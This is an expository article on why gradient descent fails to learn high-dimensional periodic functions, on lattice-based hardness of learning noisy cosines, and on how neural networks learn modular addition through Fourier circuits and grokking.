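If we replace the bits of a parity function with real numbers, parity becomes a wave in many dimensions. Let x be a list of d numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 (a standard Gaussian). The target is sin(u·x), where u is a list of d weights that the learner doesn't know. Researchers call this function a periodic neuron. It oscillates along the direction of u and is constant in every direction perpendicular to u, so the learner has to find both a direction in d dimensions and a frequency.

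The angular frequency is |u|, the length of u. For the parity of all d bits, |u| = π√d. Work on periodic neurons also often lets |u| grow in proportion to √d.

The target is easy to represent, and one sine unit does it exactly. ReLU units can approximate it. If d = 100 and |u| = 10, the sum u·x has a standard deviation of 10 and lies between −40 and 40 for all but about one input in 16,000. That range holds about 13 cycles, so roughly 100 ReLU units are enough to keep the error below 0.08 within it.

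### Two waves that barely overlap

Suppose the learner is a single sine unit, sin(w·x), which has exactly the right form. Whether gradient descent can move w towards u depends on the correlation between the two waves, the average of their product over all inputs. Since

sin(u·x) sin(w·x) = ½ cos((u − w)·x) − ½ cos((u + w)·x)

we only need the average of a cosine. The sum (u − w)·x adds up independent Gaussian numbers, so it is itself Gaussian, with variance |u − w|². The cosine of a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance s² averages exp(−s²/2). The correlation is therefore

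½ exp(−|u − w|²/2) − ½ exp(−|u + w|²/2)

The second term matters only when w is close to −u, where the learner has the target upside down. For |u| = 10 and a w on the same side as u, the correlation depends almost entirely on the distance between them:

| Distance from w to u | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.0056 |
| 5 | 0.0000019 |
| 10 | at most 10⁻²² |

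In 100 dimensions, a random direction typically makes an angle of about 84 degrees with u. A w of length 10 at that angle has a correlation of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ with the target.

A sine of one variable also has a narrow basin around the true frequency, but a search over 31,000 candidates found it. With 100 inputs, a random w of length 10 has about a 10⁻⁵⁴ chance of falling within a distance of 3 of u.

### A plateau without traps

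In *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, Shamir (2016) plots the loss surface for a small example with two Gaussian inputs. The target is cos(2πw*·x) with w* = (2, 2), and the model is cos(2πw·x) with squared loss. The loss is 0 at w* and at −w*, because the cosine has the same value for both. It rises to 0.993 at a distance of 0.5 from either solution, and at a distance of 1 it differs from 1 by about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The rest of the surface is a plateau at height 1, except for a bump around w = 0, where the loss reaches 1.5.

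Shamir counts three points of zero slope on this surface: the top of the bump and the two solutions. The formula for the loss also gives two saddle points at right angles to w*, but the loss there is within 10⁻⁹¹ of its value on the plateau. The surface has no bad local minima to get trapped in. Gradient descent fails because, in many dimensions, a random start almost always lands on the plateau, where there is no usable slope to follow.

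His main theorem extends this to any model trained by its gradient, including a network of any size and depth. The target can be any periodic function of w*·x that takes values between −1 and 1 and whose total rise and fall over one period is finite. The inputs can follow a Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians or another sufficiently smooth distribution. If the direction of w* is random, the gradient at any given weights is almost the same for every direction. For Gaussian inputs, the gradient's variance over the possible targets is at most of order exp(−c × min(d, |w*|²)), for some positive constant c.

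The proof resembles the gradient-variance bound for parities. Multiplying a wave by a bell curve blurs its frequency from a single point into a small ball around that point. If |w*| is large, the balls for different directions hardly overlap, so no function can correlate strongly with many of the targets at once. The proof works only if both d and |w*| are large. With two inputs there are few distinct directions, and with a small |w*| all the balls overlap near the origin.

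Shamir also considers a learner that receives every gradient with a tiny error, as a computer with finite precision does. With high probability, such a learner ends with the same weights whatever the hidden direction was, unless it runs for an exponential number of steps. The error in this theorem is adversarial, meaning that it takes whatever value within the limit hurts the learner most. The error in ordinary SGD instead comes from the random choice of examples.

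### Ordinary SGD, one example at a time

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved a result for SGD with exactly that natural error. Their network has one hidden layer and adds up its m units:

f(x) = σ(w₁·x) + σ(w₂·x) + … + σ(wₘ·x)

The target is y = sin(u·x) with |u| = √d. Each training step uses one new example and the correlation loss, −f(x) × y. This loss is a sum with one term per unit, so each unit's updates don't depend on the other units.

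One step changes a unit's weights by

η × y × σ′(w·x) × x

where σ′ is the slope of the activation. With ReLU units, the number y × σ′(w·x) lies between −1 and 1, and x points in a random direction. If that number had nothing to do with x, the weights would take a random walk that spreads equally in all d directions. The squared length of w would grow d times as fast as its squared component along u. The alignment r, the size of the cosine of the angle between w and u, would then stay near 1/√d, which is 0.1 for d = 100.

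In reality the number depends on x and on w, which depends on all the earlier examples. Most of the proof shows that these dependences don't turn the walk towards u. The proof needs the steps to be fairly even in size, so that a few rare, huge steps cannot determine where the weights go. Barzilai and Shamir measure this evenness with a gradient condition number, which compares the largest possible squared value of y × σ′(w·x) with the average squared value. For ReLU units and a sine target, their bound on it is 8, whatever the number of inputs.

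The walk could still drift towards u if the average gradient pointed there. Barzilai and Shamir prove that for activations with a slope of at most 1, the length of the average gradient is no more than

(1 + √d) × exp(−d(1 − r²)/2)

At d = 100 and r = 0.1, this is 11 × exp(−49.5), or about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹. Better alignment helps very little at first:

| Alignment r | Angle between w and u | Largest possible average gradient (d = 100) |
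| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 84° | 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.3 | 73° | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.5 | 60° | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.7 | 46° | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.0008 |

The bound is fairly tight. For a sine unit with a weight vector of length 1, the usual length at the start of training, the correlation formula gives an average gradient of 1.8 × 10⁻²¹ at r = 0.1, about half the bound.

The gradient from a single example, by contrast, has a length of about 5 for a ReLU unit, so SGD would need something like 10⁴² examples to detect the signal by averaging. Over T steps, the drift grows in proportion to T and the random walk in proportion to √T, so the drift catches up only after about 1/(3.5 × 10⁻²¹)², or 8 × 10⁴⁰, steps.

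The theorem itself guarantees much less than this. It states that for large enough d, the loss stays within an exponentially small distance of its starting value for the first exp(d^(1/3)) steps, with probability at least 1 − 2m × exp(−d^(1/3)):

| Inputs d | Steps covered by the theorem |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 billion |

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the failure probability in the theorem can be as high as 9%. The theorem also holds only for large enough d, without specifying how large. The power 1/3 comes from the method of proof, which has to control the random fluctuations over all the steps at once, and Barzilai and Shamir note that any power below 1/2 would work. The theorem therefore establishes that the training time grows faster than any power of d, but it doesn't reliably predict the time for a particular problem with 100 inputs.

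The result also covers sine activations, where every hidden unit has the form of the target and a single unit with w = u would solve the problem. Training still fails as long as the number of units grows no faster than a power of d. SIREN can fit a wave of one variable because some of its many starting frequencies are close to the right one. In d dimensions, no feasible number of units makes that likely.

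### What the theorem adds to statistical queries

Statistical-query bounds had already suggested that periodic neurons are exponentially hard for gradient methods to learn. But these bounds let an adversary choose the error in each average, and Barzilai and Shamir point out several problems where this makes them far too pessimistic about SGD.

In one of these, the inputs are d fair coin flips written as 1 and −1, and the label is a copy of one of them. Multiplying the label by each input always gives 1 at the copied position and a random sign everywhere else. With a million inputs, 30 examples identify the right position with a probability above 99.9%. SGD on a suitable two-layer network also needs only about log d steps. A learner that receives the whole list of averages, with an adversarial error limited only in its total length, can't find the position from so few examples. The lists for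 two different positions are so close that the error must be below about 1/√d, and achieving that for a general list takes about d examples, which here is a million.

Barzilai and Shamir's theorem avoids the problem because it tracks the errors that SGD actually makes. It is also consistent with the artificial networks that Abbe and Sandon used to make SGD learn parities. Some units in those networks stop receiving gradient at certain times, so the gradient condition number becomes infinite and the theorem does not apply.

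In exchange, the theorem makes several assumptions about the training:

- The loss is the correlation loss, not squared loss or cross-entropy. With those losses the units affect one another's training, which the proof for networks of this width does not allow for.
- The network adds up its units with fixed, equal output weights, and only the hidden weights learn.
- The starting weights come from a bell curve with variance 1/d, and the learning rate is at most 1/d.
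- Each step uses a single new example. Barzilai and Shamir expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples.
- The activation has a bounded slope that doesn't fade away on average, however large the weights become. ReLU, GELU and sine all meet this condition. Barzilai and Shamir also list the sigmoid, but its slope tends to zero for large sums, so it seems to fail the condition as they state it.

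A more general version of Barzilai and Shamir's theorem covers deep networks of almost any design. It requires the number of inputs to be much larger than the width of the first layer, and it assumes that the gradient condition number stays moderate, which they can't prove.

The difficulty depends on |u| growing with d. If |u| stays at 1 while d grows, the factor exp(−|u|²/2) is 0.61 and the gradient is no longer hidden. Some other targets are hard for SGD even at fixed frequencies, though less so. When the target is a product of p ≥ 2 smooth functions, each with average zero and its own hidden direction, standard SGD needs at least about d^(p−1) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of steps grows similarly for the parity of a few chosen bits.

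### Finding the direction from d + 1 examples

These results don't rule out learning sin(u·x) with other algorithms. Gaussian elimination solves parity by using individual examples exactly, and a similar approach works for waves. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) gives a method that recovers v, up to its sign, from only d + 1 examples of cos(2πv·x) with Gaussian inputs. If the labels were simply v·x, any method would need d examples to solve for the d unknown coordinates of v, so the cosine adds only one to the number needed.

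Suppose there is only one input, x, and the label is cos(2πvx), where v = 2.3 but the learner doesn't know this. The label for x = 1 gives the distance from v to the nearest whole number, which is 0.3, so v must be 0.3, 0.7, 1.3, 1.7, 2.3, 2.7 and so on, or the negative of one of these. A second example, x = √2, gives a distance of 0.2527 between v × √2 and the nearest whole number. Among the small positive candidates, only 2.3 fits, because 2.3 × √2 = 3.2527. The candidate 3.7 comes close, with a distance of 0.2326.

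With d inputs, undoing the cosine for example i gives the distance zᵢ from v·xᵢ to the nearest whole number kᵢ, so

v·xᵢ = kᵢ + zᵢ or kᵢ − zᵢ

Any d + 1 lists of d numbers satisfy some equation c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0, and we can calculate the coefficients from the inputs alone. The sums v·xᵢ have to satisfy the same equation:

c₁(k₁ ± z₁) + c₂(k₂ ± z₂) + … = 0

The only unknowns here are the kᵢ and the signs, which are all whole numbers. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, can find small whole numbers that satisfy such an equation. Once it has found them, every label becomes an ordinary linear equation for v.

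The method needs extremely accurate labels. In the example with one input, an uncertainty of 0.02 would be enough to make 3.7 fit as well as 2.3. With more unknowns, far more combinations of whole numbers nearly satisfy the equation. LLL guarantees only that its solution is within an exponential factor of the smallest, so the labels need enough digits to rule out all these combinations.

Song and colleagues proved that the method works if the label errors are below about exp(−d³), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100, this condition requires labels that are correct to more than 400,000 decimal places, whereas standard double-precision arithmetic has about 16. The running time of LLL grows roughly as the sixth power of d.

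### With noise, as hard as breaking a cipher

For larger errors, Song and colleagues proved that no fast method exists unless a standard assumption in cryptography is false. The assumption concerns lattices, which are sets of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of given vectors, like the corners of the tiles on an endless floor but in many dimensions. The shortest vector problem is to find the nonzero lattice point closest to the origin. In the approximate version, any nonzero lattice point within a given factor of that shortest distance is acceptable. Cryptographers widely believe that no algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can solve the approximate problem for every lattice in polynomial time when the factor is a fixed power of d.

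The proof connects the two problems through a third, which cryptographers call continuous learning with errors. Each example consists of a Gaussian input x and a number between −1/2 and 1/2. The task is to tell whether the number is v·x plus a little noise, with the nearest whole number subtracted, or is random and unrelated to x.

A fast learner for noisy cosines would solve this task. We multiply each number by 2π and take the cosine. If the numbers came from v·x, the results are labels of a cosine target with slight errors, because removing a whole number before multiplying by 2π doesn't change the cosine. Otherwise the results are unrelated to x. We then train the learner on some of these examples and test it on new ones. If its predictions beat the best constant guess, the numbers came from v·x. Bruna and others had already proved that any fast method for this task would yield a fast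 quantum algorithm for the approximate shortest vector problem.

The learner in this argument can be anything. It doesn't have to use gradients, and it can return a large network or any other program in place of a cosine. It only has to beat a constant guess by a margin that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/d. The difficulty depends on the size of the errors in the labels:

| Largest error in a label | What Song and colleagues proved |
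| --- | --- |
| 1 or more | Learning is impossible, because every label could be 0 |
| A small constant, such as 0.0001 | A search that takes exponential time finds the direction |
| A fixed power of 1/d | No polynomial-time method works if the lattice assumption holds |
| Below about exp(−d³) | Lattice reduction works in polynomial time |

The exponential search in the second row is a grid search that covers the sphere of possible directions with closely spaced candidates and counts how many examples fit each one. With 100 inputs, 20 cycles per unit and errors of 0.0001, it would have to test around 10³⁶⁰ candidates. A modest number of examples is enough to identify the direction, so the obstacle is computing time. For errors between those in the last two rows, the theorems don't settle whether a fast method exists.

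### Lower frequencies and ReLU networks

The gradient theorems and the lattice theorem cover different waves. Song and colleagues' lattice theorem requires a frequency of at least 2√d cycles per unit, an angular frequency of about 12.6√d. Barzilai and Shamir's wave has an angular frequency of |u| = √d, which is too slow for the lattice argument as it stood in 2021.

In 2022, Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan filled most of this gap. They proved that the continuous problem is at least as hard as ordinary learning with errors, even when the frequency grows only as a small power of d. Ordinary learning with errors asks for a hidden list of whole numbers, given noisy linear equations in arithmetic that wraps around. Noisy parity is a related problem in which the arithmetic tracks only odd and even. The step from noisy cosines to the continuous problem works at any frequency that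 grows faster than √(log d), so the hardness carries over to cosines with these low frequencies.

The hardness probably does not extend to much lower frequencies. At an angular frequency of √(2 log d), the factor exp(−|u|²/2) equals 1/d, which is large enough to detect with a number of examples that grows as a power of d.

In 2024, Shuchen Li, Ilias Zadik and Manolis Zampetakis extended the result to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, whose width grows as a power of d. The labels contain Gaussian noise instead of errors chosen by an adversary. Under the same kind of lattice assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm learns all such networks from Gaussian inputs, even when the noise is as small as a power of 1/d.

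### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published results on lattices, including a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than earlier methods. Since the hardness of noisy cosines depends on a lattice assumption, we need to know which lattices the algorithm covers.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), distinguishes structured from unstructured lattices. Structured lattices have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient. The new algorithm attacks one family of structured lattices, module lattices. For a fixed number of structured blocks, its running time is about n^(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent, where n measures the size of each block. That grows faster than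 any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

Song and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm works on all lattices, including unstructured ones, so a method that works only on module lattices doesn't contradict their assumption. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind cryptography that uses them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that even for structured lattices the advantage appears only at extremely large block sizes. CIRG also mentions recent classical attacks that take slightly less than exponential time, but they too work only on structured lattices.

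An earlier claim, Daniel Simon's 2026 announcement of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, would have been a more direct threat. By 15 August, Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm cannot solve the problem it was built for, according to an update in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Their proof concerns the algorithm itself, so a better analysis would not make it work. Even a working algorithm of this kind would not make gradient descent better at finding u, because the theorems of Shamir and of Barzilai and Shamir do not rely on assumptions about lattices.

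## Modular addition: periodic structure that networks do learn

Modular addition is periodic, like a sine wave, and ordinary networks learn it from random starting weights. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b and keep the remainder after dividing by p, written (a + b) mod p. A clock does this with p = 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Both numbers run from 0 to p − 1, so the complete table has p² entries, and for p = 2 it is XOR.

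In most experiments, the network receives a and b each as a one-hot input, a list of p values with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. This input doesn't show that 4 comes after 3. A hidden unit has a separate weight for each number, so its weighted sum is its weight for a plus its weight for b. The network returns p scores, one for each possible answer, and predicts the answer with the highest score.

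### Adding by rotating

Place the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … goes round the circle before it repeats. Adding b is a rotation by the angle wb, and the angle-addition formulas give the new position:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

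Complete turns leave the position unchanged, so the remainder takes care of itself. To read off the answer, the network can give each candidate c the score

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

This score is 1 for the right answer. If p is prime, as in nearly all the experiments below, the score is lower for every wrong answer.

Take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, where the answer is 7 mod 5 = 2. With k = 1, the two numbers lie at 216° and 288°. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The formulas give a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588 for the sum, which is the point at 144°, the position of the number 2. These are the scores for both available frequencies:

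| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| k = 2 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough in principle, but the margin between the right answer and the nearest wrong ones shrinks as p grows. For p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.9985. Adding up all 56 frequencies gives the right answer a score of 56 and every wrong answer a score of −0.5.

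### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on part of such tables and tested them on the rest. The networks first fitted every training example while getting the unseen entries wrong. Long after the training loss had become tiny, they began to get the unseen entries right. Power and colleagues called this delay grokking. It depended on weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step.

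In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed such a network and found that it used the rotation method. It had turned each number into cosines and sines of a few frequencies and combined them with the angle-addition formulas. Researchers tested the network with these frequencies removed and with only these frequencies kept, and found that its correct answers on unseen pairs depended on them. Researchers now call this part of the network a Fourier circuit.

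A single hidden layer can do the same thing with units that square their weighted sum. Suppose a unit's weight for the number j is cos(wj + φ), where φ is a phase, or sideways shift. Its weighted sum is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

Squaring this doubles the angle in the last factor, so the result contains a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. If the unit's output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + 2φ), the unit adds to the score of c the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) times

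cos w(a + b − c) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)

The first term is the score we want. The other two depend on φ and cancel when the units that share a frequency have evenly spread phases.

The factor in front does not cancel, and it weakens a frequency for some pairs. In the example with p = 5, it is 0.65 for k = 1 and only 0.10 for k = 2. The combined scores for answers 0 to 4 are then −0.5, 0.125, 0.75, 0.125 and −0.5. The right answer, 2, still scores highest, but 1 and 3 score higher than 0 and 4 because they are 2a and 2b mod 5. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that these two false peaks appear for every prime p above 2. When a and b differ, each false peak is half as high as the true one, measured from the score of the remaining answers.

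This structure also appeared in trained ReLU networks. With p = 23, 512 hidden units and the whole addition table as training data, every unit ended up with a single frequency in both its input and its output weights. The output phase was twice the input phase, the phases were evenly spread, and the units together covered all 11 frequencies. Replacing ReLU in the finished network with |x|, x² or x⁴ left the accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with x or x³ cut it to about 4%, which is chance. Only the |x| part of ReLU produces the doubled angle.

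To study grokking, He and colleagues trained on three quarters of the table with strong weight decay. They describe three stages:

- By about step 2,200, the network had memorised the training pairs. Accuracy on the test pairs was around 70%, but only because the network adds the two inputs' weights and so treats 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as the same input. On pairs whose mirror image was also missing from the training data, it was always wrong.
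- Until about step 10,000, the loss kept pushing up the strongest frequency in each unit while weight decay removed the weaker ones. The test loss fell sharply.
- After that, the training loss was almost zero and weight decay did most of the work. The weights shrank, and test accuracy crept towards 100%.

In the first stage, the network already had a rough version of the right solution, in which many units had one frequency that was stronger than the others mixed in with it.

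### Why each unit ends with one frequency

At small starting weights, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and the units hardly affect one another. He and colleagues showed that, for squared units and the complete table, the frequencies within a unit then also evolve separately. Let α be the size of a frequency's wave in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. Then

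growth rate of α = 2p × α × β × cos D

growth rate of β = p × α² × cos D

Training also moves D towards zero, so growth speeds up as the phases line up. Once they are aligned, larger waves grow proportionally faster. For example, if α is √2 times β, then β grows at a rate of 2pβ². If β starts at 1.1 for one frequency and 1 for another, the first reaches 100 when the second reaches 9.9. The simplified network that learned the parity of a few bits had the same kind of growth.

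He and colleagues call this a lottery, in which each frequency's starting size and phase difference determine whether it wins. When all the frequencies in a unit start at the same size, the one with the smallest phase difference wins with high probability. Their theorems cover only early training and assume squared units, which train badly in practice because a few well-aligned units outgrow the rest. ReLU units avoid this problem but pick up small amounts of multiples of the main frequency.

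This analysis begins by writing the weights as waves, so it takes for granted that waves are the right patterns to follow. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data instead. A probability signature is a table of conditional probabilities, such as how often each combination of second number and answer occurs with a given first number. Three steps lead from these tables to single frequencies:

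1. Knowing a alone says nothing about the answer, because every answer is equally likely. The parts of the gradient that depend on one number at a time therefore cancel, and the largest remaining part comes from the curvature of the activation near zero.
2. That part depends on which answer goes with which b. For a given a, the answer is always b shifted by a places around the circle.
3. Shifting a wave gives a wave of the same frequency, so the shifts never mix frequencies. Each frequency in a unit grows or shrinks independently of the others.

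Their network has separate weights for the first and second number, so each frequency has three waves in a unit. Each wave grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks it at a rate λ. If all three have the same size s and matching phases, then

growth rate of s = C × s² − λ × s

where C is a constant. The wave grows if s is above λ/C and dies out if it is below. Weight decay therefore acts as a filter, and doubling it doubles the size a wave needs to survive. In most units nothing survives. In the rest, the first frequency to take off dominates, and its output phase approaches the sum of its two input phases.

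This account explains some failures too. Tanh has no curvature at zero, and networks with tanh or linear units generalised very poorly, whereas those with squared units or ReLU did well. Wang and colleagues also compared their simplified equations with a real network for p = 7. About half of the 50 units developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of these, compared with 33% for guessing among the three frequencies. Wang and colleagues don't claim the equations hold throughout training.

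The same method predicts which patterns appear for other operations. For the bitwise XOR of two numbers from 0 to 63, the patterns that keep their shape are the parities of subsets of the six bits. In the experiment, growing units settled on single parities. Parity is easy to learn in this setting because each six-bit number is one symbol with its own weight, so the network can store a parity as a list of 64 weights without identifying which bits belong to it.

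### Wrong labels and weight decay

Wang and colleagues tested the filter with p = 113, 2,000 GELU units and 80% of the table for training. They replaced 10% of the training labels with random answers and varied the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Correct training labels | Random training labels | Unseen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Fitted | Fitted | 0% accuracy |
| 0.0001 | Nearly all fitted | Nearly all fitted | Nearly 100% |
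| 0.0005 | Fitted | Ignored | High accuracy |
| 0.001 | Training fails | Training fails | Training fails |

Without weight decay, the network memorized the addition table. Seeing a + b did not help it with b + a, because the two numbers have separate weights. With a weight decay of 0.0005, most units shrank to zero, and those that grew had a single dominant frequency. Almost all of the gradient that made them grow came from the correctly labelled examples. With a weight decay of 0.001, the decay outweighs the gradient even for useful waves, and all the weights go to zero.

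In the first 100 passes through the data, the loss fell faster on the randomly labelled examples than on the correct ones. This is surprising because random labels contain no rule, and the network in the image experiment by Basri and colleagues fitted wrong labels last. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to how many examples share both an input number and a label, since such examples help each other early in training. A correct addition table has no such pairs, because 3 + b gives a different answer for every b, but a random label can match the label of another example with the same input number. In a complete table with 10% random labels, a randomly labelled example has about 2 such partners on average, and a correct one has about 0.2.

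They tested this by replacing the random labels with labels from a different rule, under which every answer occurs exactly once for each first number and once for each second number, so these labels can coincide only with labels from the addition rule. As expected from the counting, whichever group of examples, correctly or wrongly labelled, made up less than half of the data now led.

### Longer sums

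*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) studies sums of m numbers. Its networks use the same weights for every position, so the input is in effect a count of how often each number occurs.

Two sine units are provably enough to add any fixed number m of terms modulo p. In one solution, the first unit's weight for the number j is 2πj/p, so its weighted sum is 2πS/p, where S is the ordinary sum. Adding a multiple of p to S doesn't change the sine. The second unit's weights are each larger by π/(2m), which adds π/2 over m numbers and turns the sine into a cosine. Output weights of sin(2πc/p) and cos(2πc/p) then give answer c the score cos(2π(S − c)/p). For p = 97, the network has 388 weights. If the second unit has a bias of π/2 instead of larger weights, the same network works for every m.

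ReLU networks need at least (m − p)/(p + 2) hidden units. As we change the m inputs from 0 to 1, one at a time, their sum S rises from 0 to m and the answer goes through about m/p cycles, which requires a similar number of kinks in the network's output. The bound grows slowly and linearly with m. For p = 97, it requires no hidden units when m ≤ 97 and 101 when m = 10,000.

A ReLU network without biases, however wide, cannot get all sums right at two different lengths unless the lengths leave the same remainder when divided by p. For example, the inputs for 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 are counts of 2 and 3 for the same symbol. Multiplying the input by 1.5 multiplies all the network's scores by 1.5, so it gives the same answer to both, although the sums are 2 and 3.

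Huang and Li then trained both kinds of network:

- With equal widths and training sets, the sine networks had higher test accuracy than the ReLU networks, and they reached a given accuracy with fewer units.
- They trained networks of 1,024 units on sums of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 numbers. With at least 8,000 examples, the sine networks were perfect at these lengths and almost perfect on sums of up to 811 numbers. The ReLU networks struggled even at the training lengths and fell to chance on long sums. For each accuracy, Huang and Li report the best of several weight-decay settings, which flatters both kinds of network.
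- Adding biases to the sine units kept accuracy high over a wider range of lengths and weight-decay settings.
- In a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, sine units needed far fewer examples than ReLU or GELU units to add three numbers mod 97.

These sine networks succeed where gradient descent on sin(wx) failed, probably because of the one-hot input. Each input is now the number of times a symbol occurs, which is at most 19 in training, rather than a quantity as large as 1,000, and every weight has a suitable value within half a turn of zero. There is also more than one right frequency, and for p = 97 any of the 48 works.

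### A hidden multiplier

*Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-Frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) need not contradict these results, because it studies a different target, x → ax mod p, where x is the input and the multiplier a is a hidden number that the learner has to find. The wave cos(2πax/p) has frequency a/p, so finding a is a whole-number version of the search for one unknown frequency.

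They proved that the variance of the gradient over the possible multipliers shrinks at least as fast as 1/√p, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their measurements it shrank as fast as 1/p. Functions with different multipliers are only nearly uncorrelated, so the proof adapts the gradient-variance bound for parities to cover them. They proved the same kind of bound for waves of one real variable with a large random frequency.

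At p = 97, 1/√p is about 0.1, which rules out very little. For a prime with 40 binary digits, it is about a millionth. The resulting limit on training is weaker. A method that receives slightly wrong gradients needs more than about p^(1/6) steps to tell multipliers apart, which is only about 100 steps for the larger prime.

Their experiments on the last binary digit of ax mod p used networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer and 3,500 training examples. Training succeeded less often as p gained digits. A network trained to output all the digits failed for a 40-digit prime. Their experiment on real-valued waves is less informative, because too little data or training could also explain the failure. It used 1,000 points between −100 and 100 and only 100 steps of Adam. A wave with a frequency of 100 makes 20,000 cycles over that range, so there was one training point for every 20 cycles.

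As with parity, an algorithm that does exact arithmetic on individual examples can easily find a. If p = 7 and x = 3 gives 5, then a must be 4, because 4 × 3 = 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. One example with nonzero x is enough for any prime p.

### Why the results agree

In ordinary modular addition there is no hidden number to find. The target is the same every time, so a bound on how much the gradient varies between targets says nothing about it. The experiments also differ in how often the network sees each symbol:

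| Experiment | p | Training examples | Times each number appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues, two numbers | 23 | 397 | About 34 |
| Wang and colleagues, two numbers | 113 | 10,215 | About 90 in each position |
| Huang and Li, three numbers in a transformer | 97 | 4,000 to 24,000 | 124 to 742 |
| Takhanov and colleagues, hidden multiplier | 40 binary digits | 3,500 | Almost always 0 or 1 |

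A network with one-hot inputs has to learn each symbol's position on the circle, and it can do so only from examples that contain the symbol. In an addition table, each symbol is paired with many others, and these pairings determine its position relative to theirs. In x → ax mod p, every x occurs alone, so a network with one-hot inputs could only memorise the examples it has seen, whatever the value of p. Takhanov and colleagues don't state how they encoded x. If they used its binary digits, the same inputs would have recurred across examples, but the network would have had to learn a function that changes very rapidly with x.

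The share of possible inputs seen matters less than these counts. The 24,000 examples in the transformer experiment are under 3% of the 912,673 ordered triples, yet each number appears hundreds of times. For a table with two numbers, the share does matter. Wang and colleagues estimate that the variance of the random error in the gradient is proportional to (1 − ρ + α)/ρ, where ρ is the share of the table in the training set and α is the share of random labels. With 10% random labels, reducing the training set from 80% of the table to 20% makes this variance 12 times as large.

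Longer sums are hard mainly when the numbers have hidden multipliers. For the sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ mod p, where the multipliers a₁, …, aₙ are hidden, Takhanov and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Ke Yang. It shows that statistical-query algorithms need a running time of about p^((n−1)/2) to do clearly better than guessing on yes-or-no questions about the sum. With p = 97 and 11 numbers, that is about 9 billion. Hidden-subset parity is the case p = 2, where each multiplier is 0 or 1. In Huang and Li's sums, every multiplier is 1 and all positions share their weights, so the network has no multipliers to discover.

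### Language models

Parts of ordinary addition are periodic. The last digit of a sum is the sum mod 10, and whether it is even or odd depends on the sum mod 2. Tianyi Zhou, Deqing Fu, Vatsal Sharan and Robin Jia found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) that a language model uses slowly varying features to estimate the size of the answer and rapidly oscillating ones for the periodic parts, such as whether the answer is even. Models that they trained on addition from scratch used only the slowly varying features and were less accurate. Giving such a model the number representations of a pre-trained one restored its accuracy.
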